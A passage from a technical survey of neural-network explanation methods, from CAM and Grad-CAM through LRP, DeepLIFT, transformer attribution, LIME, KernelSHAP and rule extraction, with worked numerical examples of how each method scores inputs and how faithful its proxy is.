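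The maps locate objects well. On ImageNet's localisation test, CAM failed on 37.1% of images, compared with 46.4% for gradient maps. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, did only slightly better than CAM, failing on 34.2%, even though its training included marked object locations. CAM also distinguishes between classes. In one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. However, most networks need new final layers and further training before CAM can explain them, and in most of Zhou and colleagues' tests these changes lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

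### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special ending by replacing CAM's weights with gradients. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the logit back as far as a chosen convolutional layer, usually the last one. Averaging the gradient over the Z positions of feature map k gives its weight:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_k(i, j)

The map is then ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In a network with CAM's ending, the gradient is w_k at every position, so the two methods produce the same map apart from the ReLU.

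Suppose the class is "bird" and the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. A₁ responds to beaks and has the value 4 in its top-left cell. A₂ responds to fur and has the value 2 in its bottom-right cell. The weight is 0.5 for A₁ and −1 for A₂.

| Position | A₁ | A₂ | 0.5 A₁ − A₂ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
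| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The map marks the beak but not the fur. In a network with the final layers CAM requires, the evidence for and against "bird" would cancel, giving a logit of 2 − 2 = 0, yet the heatmap would still have a bright spot over the beak.

Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative scores because these probably belong to other classes in the image. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the requested class and located objects less well. To recover the negative evidence, they reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and the map keeps only a 2 at bottom right, over the fur. This marks the region whose removal would make the network more confident in "bird".

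Grad-CAM also loses precise information about position. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell in the example would cover 112 by 112 pixels. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network Selvaraju and colleagues tested, has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth outline of a Grad-CAM heatmap comes from enlarging this grid and does not trace anything the network detected.

Averaging the gradients also loses information about position. A weight of 0.5 for A₁ could come from a gradient of 0.5 in all four cells or from a gradient of 2 at bottom left and 0 elsewhere. In the second case, a slight change to the activation at top left would not affect the logit, but Grad-CAM would still mark that cell.

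Grad-CAM can also produce a clear map for a class that the network considers very unlikely. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness, which is useful for locating objects, but it is a weakness when explaining the decision because the map looks much the same whether the network accepts or rejects the class.

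"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" measures faithfulness by comparing its maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, even though guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures. But 0.254 is still a weak correlation, and occlusion maps are an imperfect standard because they miss redundant evidence.

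### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how the backward signal passes through each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through if the unit's input was positive during the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus's earlier deconvolutional network, or "deconvnet", ignores the forward pass and lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two rules by requiring both conditions. The table shows what each rule passes on for four combinations of input and signal.

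| Unit's input, forward | Signal arriving, backward | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues designed the method to show which patterns in an image activate a particular unit, and they acknowledge that its result is not a true gradient. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out only if it is connected to the output by at least one path where every hidden unit is active and every derivative is positive.

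Guided backpropagation ignores evidence that raises the output by lowering a hidden unit that counts against it. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) from the previous section, drawn as a network, has a hidden unit h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) and the output 1 − h. At (0.2, 0.2), raising either input lowers h and so raises the output, and the gradient is (1, 1). But guided backpropagation discards the signal reaching the hidden unit because it is negative (−1), and so scores both inputs 0. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the method fails on this network when the output is saturated. It also fails at points like this one, where the output is still rising and an ordinary gradient would work.

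Guided maps are sharp but depend little on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the guided maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph were almost identical. They also showed such maps to 43 people and asked which object each one depicted. People named the right class for 44% of the guided maps, and for 61% when the maps were multiplied by Grad-CAM's. Guided maps also change little when random weights replace a network's trained ones.

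### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, pass back the output itself instead of a gradient. Their method, LRP, starts with an amount of "relevance" equal to the output f(x) and divides it among the units of the layer below, then the next, until it reaches the pixels. The total must stay the same in every layer. In the basic rule, unit k gives each of its inputs i a share in proportion to what that input supplied during the forward pass:

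R_i←k = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ik is the weight of its connection to unit k, and the sum covers all of k's inputs. A unit's relevance is the total of the shares it receives.

Suppose a unit with relevance 2 received 3 from one input and −1 from another. The rule passes back 3 and −1. If the inputs had supplied 3 and −2.9, their sum would be only 0.1, and the rule would pass back 60 and −58. These still add up to 2, but they are a poor measure of either input's importance. One remedy, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the shares become 30 and −29, which add up to 1, so half of the relevance is lost.

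*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presents another remedy, the αβ-rule, which divides supporting and opposing relevance separately. With α = 1 and β = 0, the supporting input in either case receives all of the 2 and the opposing input receives nothing. With α = 2 and β = 1, the supporting input receives 4 and the opposing input receives −2. Both settings conserve the total, so conservation cannot determine which is right. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that many algorithms satisfy the constraints they use to define LRP, and they construct a rule that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that using different rules in different layers produces more faithful maps than any single rule, and warn that some rules give relevance to a feature the model ignores.

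LRP uses the activations and weights along every connection, but Shrikumar and colleagues note that its original rules, apart from the adjustments for numerical stability, are equivalent to gradient × input up to a scaling factor. With these rules, LRP therefore has the same problem with saturation. In the two-input network at (1, 1), the hidden unit outputs zero and the whole output of 1 comes from the constant in 1 − h, so no relevance reaches either input.

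### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT avoids this problem by running the network twice, once on the input and once on a baseline. It then passes the changes between the two runs back through the network. For each unit, it computes a multiplier, which is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. It multiplies these along each path, as the chain rule does with derivatives.

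In the two-input network, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the hidden unit's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The unit's multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input, −1/−2 = 0.5, whereas its gradient at (1, 1) is 0. Each input has a weight of −1 into the hidden unit, and the hidden unit has a weight of −1 into the output, so the multiplier from each input to the output is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Both inputs changed by 1, so each receives a contribution of 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same contributions, but this method needs only a single backward pass.

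This calculation uses the Rescale rule, which can fail when one unit receives both positive and negative changes. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a network that computes the smaller of two inputs as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). At (5, 3), the Rescale rule assigns 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, even though lowering x₁ below 3 would also lower the output. Their second rule, RevealCancel, tracks positive and negative changes separately, averages over the two orders in which they could occur, and assigns 1.5 to each input. DeepLIFT users therefore have to report the rule as well as the baseline. Twin systems use DeepLIFT scores as weights for retrieving similar cases.

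### Scores for inputs, not steps of a calculation

Gilpin and colleagues compare explanations of a network's processing to a program trace, which lists steps in order and shows how each step used earlier results. Most saliency maps contain no such steps. For example, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives both inputs a score of 0.5 at (1, 1) for three different functions: x₁x₂, where both inputs are necessary; min(1, x₁ + x₂), where either is enough; and (x₁ + x₂)/2, where each adds half. The scores are correct, but they don't show how the function combined the inputs.

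LRP and DeepLIFT come closer to the description by Gilpin and colleagues, because they compute a score for every internal unit before they score the pixels. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes this further with DynamicLRP, which follows the graph of individual operations that software such as PyTorch records to compute gradients. These scores could mark a portion of the computation, but the usual heatmap shows only the scores for the pixels. CAM and Grad-CAM display scores for one internal layer, enlarged to look like scores for the image. The description therefore fits some of the calculations behind the maps, but few of the maps themselves.

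Their distinction between high activation and high sensitivity is more useful. A region has high activation if units respond strongly to it, and high sensitivity if changing it would greatly affect the output. The two can occur in different regions, as with the lettering and the wheel in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car. Gradient maps show only sensitivity, and guided backpropagation shows a filtered version of it. Grad-CAM multiplies activation by an average sensitivity, so a cell can be bright because its units respond strongly, because the logit is sensitive to those feature maps, or both. Gilpin and colleagues say that each technique balances the two differently, which is one reason two maps of the same decision can differ even when both are calculated correctly.

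### Attention and rollout in vision transformers

In every layer of a vision transformer, the classification token averages vectors from the image patches using attention weights that add up to one. A heatmap of these weights shows how much of each patch's vector enters the average, but not what the vector contains or whether the class score depends on it. Suppose the token gives one patch a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the first patch's vector has no effect on the class score and the second's would add 5 at full weight, they contribute 0 and 0.5, so the patch with the lower weight contributes more.

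Raw attention weights are also the same for every class, and they don't account for the fact that after the first layer each patch's vector already contains information from other patches. Attention rollout accounts for this mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. If the classification token gives a weight of 0.5 to patch A, and patch A gave a weight of 0.6 to patch B in an earlier layer, this path adds 0.3 to B's score. Rollout still leaves out the content of the vectors and the class. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, add that it tends to make all patches look equally important.

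AttnLRP (2024) extends relevance propagation to transformers. LRP's original rules divide relevance among the terms of a sum, but attention also multiplies vectors by weights from a softmax. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes AttnLRP's main addition as a set of rules for redistributing relevance through that softmax. In one of its examples, though, AttnLRP marked different features after the image was rotated by 5° and shifted 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically.

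### BiCAM: keeping the negative evidence

Su and Luo's method, BiCAM, adapts Grad-CAM to transformers and leaves out the ReLU. For each patch, it multiplies the classification token's attention weight by the agreement between the patch's vector and the gradient of the logit, then sums the results over the later layers. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse. In the 2 by 2 example, a signed map would keep both the 2 and the −2. A negative score means that the patch's features point in a direction that lowers the logit for small changes, but removing the patch may not raise the logit.

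Su and Luo tested faithfulness by deleting patches one at a time, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. They then measured the area between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382, the best competing method 0.369 and rollout 0.269.

Their choice of settings complicates the result because it favoured overlap with the objects in the images over faithfulness, meaning how well the maps predicted the network's behaviour. On VOC, a set of photographs with marked objects, they used the last 8 of 12 layers because this gave the best overlap, 0.370 compared with 0.284 for all 12. But using all 12 layers gave better faithfulness, 0.475 compared with 0.463. Softening the attention weights raised faithfulness further, to 0.490, and cut the overlap to 0.206.

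### DAVE: the weights a network applies

DAVE starts from the observation that each transformer layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. A layer that multiplies a number by itself is the simplest case. At x = 3, it applies a weight of 3 and outputs 9. Its gradient is 6, because raising x also raises the weight. Multiplying input by gradient gives 18, twice the output, while multiplying input by the applied weight gives exactly 9. In general, for a layer F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is the matrix of applied weights and B a constant,

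gradient of F = L(X) + (change in L as X changes) × X

Wróbel and colleagues keep the first term and drop the second, which they find can amplify small fluctuations. They then average the applied weights over noisy copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad, and over slightly rotated and shifted copies, undoing each rotation or shift before averaging. This removes grid patterns caused by cutting the image into patches. Finally, they multiply the averaged weights by the input.

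Without the second term, the applied weights at an image assign no importance to a patch that matters only because it changes how strongly the network attends to other patches. Averaging over altered copies of the image recovers only the part of this influence that is consistent across the copies. Wróbel and colleagues also acknowledge that the grid patterns contribute to the network's behaviour, but they remove them because the patterns are similar for every image and so explain little about any one prediction. This is reasonable for comparing predictions, but the maps look clean partly because they leave out something the network does.

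Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, use the same distinction between applied weights and gradients. In a network with only linear layers and ReLUs, the two are equal, because a ReLU's weight is a constant 0 or 1 except at the point where it switches between them. They differ in attention, in normalisation layers and in smoother versions of the ReLU. For convolutional networks, Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore also replace the ReLU's abrupt switch with a gradual one during the backward pass. Substituting their signal for the gradient in four existing procedures improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons on faithfulness, stability and localisation. Because only the backward pass changes, as in guided backpropagation, the explanation describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

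### Scoring words and image patches in language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each new token depends on all the earlier tokens, so token attribution can score the tokens in a prompt by their importance to one generated token or to a whole response. Vision-language models also treat image patches as tokens, so a single ranking can contain both patches and words.

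It is harder to trace which parts of the input support an answer when a model writes out its reasoning first, because those parts may influence the answer indirectly, through the generated words. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph in which an officer's cap supports the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Scoring only direct influence on the answer ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path of influence raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

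Their method, VTRACE, first estimates the direct influence of each token on each later one, using attention weights and the vectors they carry. If W is the matrix of these influences, scaled so that its largest entry is about 1, and γ is a factor that sets how much longer paths count, the total over all paths is

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose γ is 1, the cap's direct influence on the answer is 0.05, its influence on "badge" is 0.5, and the influence of "badge" on the answer is 0.4. The total is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, most of it indirect. W contains only positive influences, so VTRACE, like Grad-CAM, cannot show evidence against an answer.

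Yuan and colleagues also found that existing methods rank words far above image patches. When a model correctly counted two dogs, the ten tokens that two of these methods scored highest included option letters and punctuation but no image patches. To correct for this, VTRACE hides the image, then the text, then both, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the falls are 2, 6 and 7, the image's Shapley value is (2 + 7 − 6)/2 = 1.5 and the text's is 5.5, so VTRACE rescales the scores to give image patches 1.5/7, or 21%, of the total.

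Across six visual reasoning benchmarks, VTRACE improved on earlier methods in tests that remove or restore the highest-scoring tokens. Restoring the tokens VTRACE scored highest recovered the response faster, by 7.1% on the average measure, and removing them damaged the response faster, by 18.0%. The tests measure the probability of the response after tokens are removed. VTRACE uses almost the same quantity to balance image and text, so it has an advantage when image and text tokens are ranked together.

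### Attribution graphs

Attribution can also stop at internal units and score how much they influence one another. This produces a graph instead of a heatmap, which comes closest to the program trace that Gilpin and colleagues have in mind. Yuan and colleagues describe one such method, IFR, whose graph has nodes for the model's components and for each token's state at each layer.

Single units in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, which makes a graph of them hard to read. So in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic trained a substitute for some of the model's layers, built from "features" that are easier to label. In their attribution graphs, each edge shows how much one feature contributes to another for a single prompt. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from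 features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features inside the original model, it answered Sacramento.

That intervention tests a step of the computation that a heatmap of the prompt could not have identified. But the graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also hold the attention weights fixed, as DAVE does, so they do not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Because the features belong to the substitute layers, an attribution graph traces a proxy for the network, with extra nodes for whatever the proxy fails to reproduce.

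## Proxy models, and the saliency maps that are proxies

A proxy model is a simpler model built to imitate a network, either on all inputs or only near one of them. The features in an attribution graph belong to such a model, and so do the scores in many saliency maps. For example, an input gradient gives the weights of a linear model that imitates the network very close to one image. Readers can check how wrong this linear model is by comparing its predictions with the network's outputs.

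### Fidelity and complexity

Researchers judge a proxy by its fidelity and its complexity. If the proxy outputs a class, fidelity is usually the percentage of test inputs on which it chooses the same class as the network, as in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019). If it outputs a number, such as a probability, a common measure is R², which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses:

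R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − f̄)²

Here f is the network, g is the proxy, f̄ is the network's average output, and the sums run over the test inputs z. An R² of 1 means that the proxy's output equals the network's on every test input, and 0 means that the proxy does no better than always predicting f̄.

The measure of complexity depends on the kind of proxy. It may be the number of non-zero weights in a linear formula, the number of rules in a list, or the average number of tests a decision tree applies before it gives an answer. Gilpin and colleagues find proxies attractive partly because the relationship between the two measures lets researchers compare methods directly.

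A fidelity score applies only to the inputs on which it was measured. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites 34 works that compare a proxy's outputs with the original model's. For local proxies, researchers compare the outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. Some also compute fidelity separately for each class when one class is much more common than the others. If a network labels 95 of 100 scans healthy, a proxy that labels every scan healthy has an overall fidelity of 95% without explaining any of the network's decisions.

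### LIME on a photograph

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known local proxy, LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME is "model-agnostic" in that it works on any classifier, because it needs only the model's outputs.

For a photograph, the program divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. It then makes many copies, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each, and runs the network on every copy to record the probability of the class in question. Each copy z is described by a list z′, which has a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each grey one.

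The program next fits a linear formula g that predicts the network's output from these lists. It chooses the weights of g to minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original image x, so copies that resemble the original count more. The kernel width σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. To keep the formula short, the program selects K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero. It then fits their weights by ordinary least squares. The picture shows the superpixels with positive weights, and sometimes those with negative weights in another colour.

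Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 to explain a photograph that Google's Inception convolutional network classified as "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. The guitar was acoustic, and the superpixels for "electric guitar" covered the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Each explanation took about ten minutes on the hardware of the time.

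They also tested LIME on models whose important features they knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews using at most ten words per review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A simpler procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing one word often didn't change the prediction. Occlusion has the same problem when evidence is redundant, and LIME reduces it by removing many features at once.

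Using superpixels limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which LIME can't explain because showing or hiding patches can't represent the colour of the whole image. The explanation can also depend on how the image is divided into superpixels. LIME uses the Quick-Shift segmentation algorithm by default, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that other algorithms led to different explanations of the same malaria classifier.

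A linear formula also cannot express an effect that depends on a combination of features. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a neural network that rates the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. LIME assigns positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together make the sentence positive.

### A proxy for two inputs

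The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) is small enough to fit by hand. With each input either on (1) or off (0), there are four possible copies, and the function returns 0 when both inputs are off and 1 otherwise. If all four copies count equally, the best linear proxy is

g = 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

| Input | Function | Proxy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
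| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.25 | +0.25 |

The squared errors add up to 0.25, and the squared deviations of the function from its average of 0.75 add up to 0.75, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 2/3. At (1, 1), the input that needs explaining, the proxy predicts 1.25, which is more than the function can return. Anyone who has the formula can report this error, but a heatmap of the same coefficients shows only two equally bright inputs, so readers can't tell from it that the fit is poor.

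Weighting the copies by closeness changes the coefficients. Suppose each switched-off input divides a copy's weight by four, so that (1, 1) has weight 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have 1/4, and (0, 0) has 1/16. The best proxy is then 0.64 + 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂. It predicts 1.04 at (1, 1), which is close to the true output, and 0.64 at (0, 0), which is far from it. As the kernel narrows further, the coefficients approach 0, the score that occlusion gives each input when it covers one at a time. The kernel width therefore determines whether LIME's scores resemble the effect of removing one feature or a share of the whole output.

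Including the closeness weights improves one of the two usual measures of fidelity and worsens the other. The root mean squared error (RMSE) falls from 0.25 to 0.16, but R² also falls, from 2/3 to 1/3. The output hardly varies among the copies that now count most, so even a constant guess has a small error on them. A low RMSE in a narrow neighbourhood may therefore mean only that the output hardly varies there.

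KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, computes Shapley values by the same kind of regression with different weights. If k of M features are on, the copy has the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, so the proxy has to be exact at both of those points. This is why the scores satisfy completeness. With ten features, a copy with one feature on has a weight of 0.1, and a copy with five on has about 0.0014. KernelSHAP therefore attends most to copies that are almost complete or almost empty, whereas LIME attends only to those that are almost complete.

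For the two-input function, the KernelSHAP proxy is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Its coefficients are the same as in the equal-weight fit, so the heatmaps are identical. But this proxy is exact at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and wrong by 0.5 at the other two points. Its R² over the four copies, weighted equally, is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the equal-weight fit.

### Trees and rules for the whole network

A global proxy imitates the network on all inputs, usually as a decision tree or a list of if-then rules. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They run it on many inputs and train a tree on its outputs, as TREPAN did in the 1990s. Decompositional methods also use the activations of hidden units, and eclectic methods combine the two.

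*DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, is a decompositional method for networks with several hidden layers. It first trains a decision tree to predict the class from the last hidden layer. The tree might contain the rule "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1". For each condition in such rules, DeepRED trains another tree to predict from the layer below whether the condition holds, repeating this down to the inputs. It then merges the rules layer by layer, replacing each condition with the rules that predict it, and deletes contradictions such as "i₁ < 0.1 and i₁ > 0.2".

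Merging makes the rule set grow very quickly. If a rule has three conditions and four lower-level rules can satisfy each one, replacing it takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, one for every combination. If each of those also has three conditions with four replacements, the next layer down brings the total to 4,096. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, which avoids this growth by training one new tree for the whole "if" part of a rule instead of one for each condition.

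They compared the methods on a task with ten inputs between 0 and 1, in which the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two inputs exceeds 0.5. Four short rules would describe it. A version of DeepRED with a newer tree algorithm produced about 9,150 rules on average and agreed with the network on 88.1% of test examples. ECLAIRE produced 87 rules and agreed on 91.4%. A pedagogical tree produced no rules and agreed on 53%, because neither of the first two inputs predicts the class by itself, which left the tree with no useful first split.

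Using the hidden layers does not always help. On a task with the 26 letters of the alphabet, where the network was 95% accurate, the DeepRED variant agreed with the network on only 4.1% of inputs, about the rate of random guessing. The pedagogical tree reached 60.3%. ECLAIRE reached 55.7%, and 64.7% with more than 1,800 rules when its first step could also use the original inputs. On a particle-physics task, ECLAIRE needed 1,485 rules for a fidelity of 94.6%, while the pedagogical tree reached 94.1% with 151.

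Some functions need large trees whatever the extraction method. To decide whether an odd number of eight switches is on, a tree has to check every switch on every path, so it needs 2⁸ = 256 leaves. Zilke and colleagues built a network for this task by hand with only 22 hidden and output units. Comparisons between two continuous inputs, such as x₁ > x₂, are also difficult, because a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. Making the steps finer increases both the tree's fidelity and its size.

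Exact proxies do exist. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) converts a network into a tree that always gives the same answer, and *NN2Rules* (2022) does the same with a list of rules. In *NN2Rules*, the first few rules account for most of the fidelity, so a user can shorten the list and know how much fidelity is lost. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) improved the fidelity of pedagogical trees of a fixed size by choosing extra inputs for the network to label.

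*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must have some error. "Simpler" here means having lower Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. The result follows almost directly from this definition, because an explanation with no errors computes the same function as the model and so has the same complexity. A network with millions of weights can still have a short, exact proxy if the network computes something simple.

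Readers differ in how much complexity they can handle. In their paper on model-agnostic methods, Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. But they consider most global proxies either unreadable or too simple to represent the network, so they prefer local ones. Photographs add another problem, because a rule about the brightness of pixel 412 means little to anyone, even in a short list.

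### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) groups it with TREPAN in a tradition of minimising the proxy's disagreement with the original model plus a penalty for complexity. The student can be a tree, but it can also be another neural network that needs less computation and is no easier to understand.

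A student network that people can't interpret can still help produce a saliency map. *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach* (Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues, 2024) trains two small networks for each image. One generates a mask over the pixels, and the other, the student, learns to predict the original network's output from the masked image. The training data are copies of the image with random segments hidden, as in LIME, and a penalty keeps the mask small. Because the student is differentiable, the method can adjust the mask with gradients even when the original network is available only through queries. The map has a score for each pixel rather than each segment, and the student can fit a curved boundary that a linear proxy would miss. The user sees only the mask, though, and cannot inspect the student.

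### Eight methods as local linear proxies

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that LIME is not a special case. They prove that eight common methods all fit a linear formula to the network around one input x₀. Each chooses the proxy

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random changes ξ

The eight methods differ only in the neighbourhood, which is how they change the input, and the loss ℓ, which is how they measure disagreement. The table gives the neighbourhood and loss for each method, with zero as the baseline. One of the methods, C-LIME, is a variant of LIME for continuous features.

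| Method | How it changes the input | What the proxy has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Input gradient | adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies it by a random factor between 0 and 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × input | multiplies it by a random factor that approaches 1 | gradients |
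| LIME | switches features off, favouring copies near the original | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | switches features off, with the Shapley weights above | outputs |
| Occlusion | switches off one feature at a time | drops in output |

In every row the loss is a squared difference. A linear formula has the same gradient everywhere, its list of weights w, so fitting one in SmoothGrad's row means finding the single list with the smallest average squared distance to the network's gradients at many noisy copies of the input. That list is the mean of those gradients, which is the SmoothGrad map. Integrated Gradients also matches gradients, but takes them with respect to the multiplying factors, which brings in the extra multiplication by the input.

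Some rows fit the proxy description more loosely than others. The occlusion proxy predicts how much the output falls when one feature is removed, not the output itself, so its two zero weights for min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) don't predict the effect of removing both inputs. Han and colleagues also point out that LIME, as originally described, compares a proxy that takes zeros and ones with a network that takes continuous pixel values, so the proxy doesn't strictly approximate the network's function.

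They checked the equivalence on two tabular datasets, one on life expectancy by country and one on home-equity loans. For 100 test cases from each, they computed explanations with a standard software library and with their own version of the fit, and the corresponding explanations were very similar. The proofs do not depend on the type of data, but the experiments did not include images.

Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, the deconvnet, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fall outside the framework. Any proxy fitted only to a function's outputs or gradients has implementation invariance, and methods that modify backpropagation, such as DeepLIFT, lack it. For Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, Han and colleagues cite theoretical work claiming that the maps these methods produce are independent of the model. That claim fits guided backpropagation better than Grad-CAM. In a network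 with the final layers that CAM requires, Grad-CAM's scores before the ReLU are exactly the terms that add up to the logit, so they depend on the model.

Saliency maps of absolute values are also not proxy models, because without signs they cannot represent negative weights. The original gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues therefore show the weights of a proxy without their signs.

### Why SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree

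C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a linear formula to the results by least squares, without closeness weights or a limit on the number of features. It never computes a gradient, but Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that its scores and those of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, converge to the same values as the number of noisy copies grows.

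With a single feature, the proof takes two steps. Let a be a noisy copy of x with variance σ². The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a:

C-LIME score = cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

The second step is Stein's lemma. If p is the Gaussian density around x, its derivative is p′(a) = −(a − x) p(a)/σ². Integrating by parts then gives

cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da = −σ² ∫ f(a) p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a) p(a) da

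The last integral is the average gradient over noisy copies, which is the SmoothGrad score. Dividing by σ² shows that the two scores are equal. For example, for f(a) = a² at x = 3, the average gradient is 6 and the covariance is 6σ². With many features, the same argument gives Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)) for both methods, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise.

The fidelity of a SmoothGrad map can therefore be measured. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) with σ = 1, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both give each input a score of about 0.24. A C-LIME proxy with these scores as its weights has an R² of about 0.48, so it accounts for only about half of the variation in the output. SmoothGrad heatmaps don't show R², but anyone could compute it from the same noisy copies.

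The theorem concerns averages over unlimited samples. With finite samples, Agarwal and colleagues' bound for C-LIME grows slightly faster than the number of features, while their bound for SmoothGrad grows only with the logarithm of that number. In experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds suggest, and SmoothGrad converged faster. The theorem also depends on both methods using the same Gaussian noise, so it does not apply to LIME on photographs, which hides whole segments. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, therefore goes too far in inferring from it that the distinction between perturbation and gradient methods is, on average, not meaningful.

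### No proxy is best in every neighbourhood

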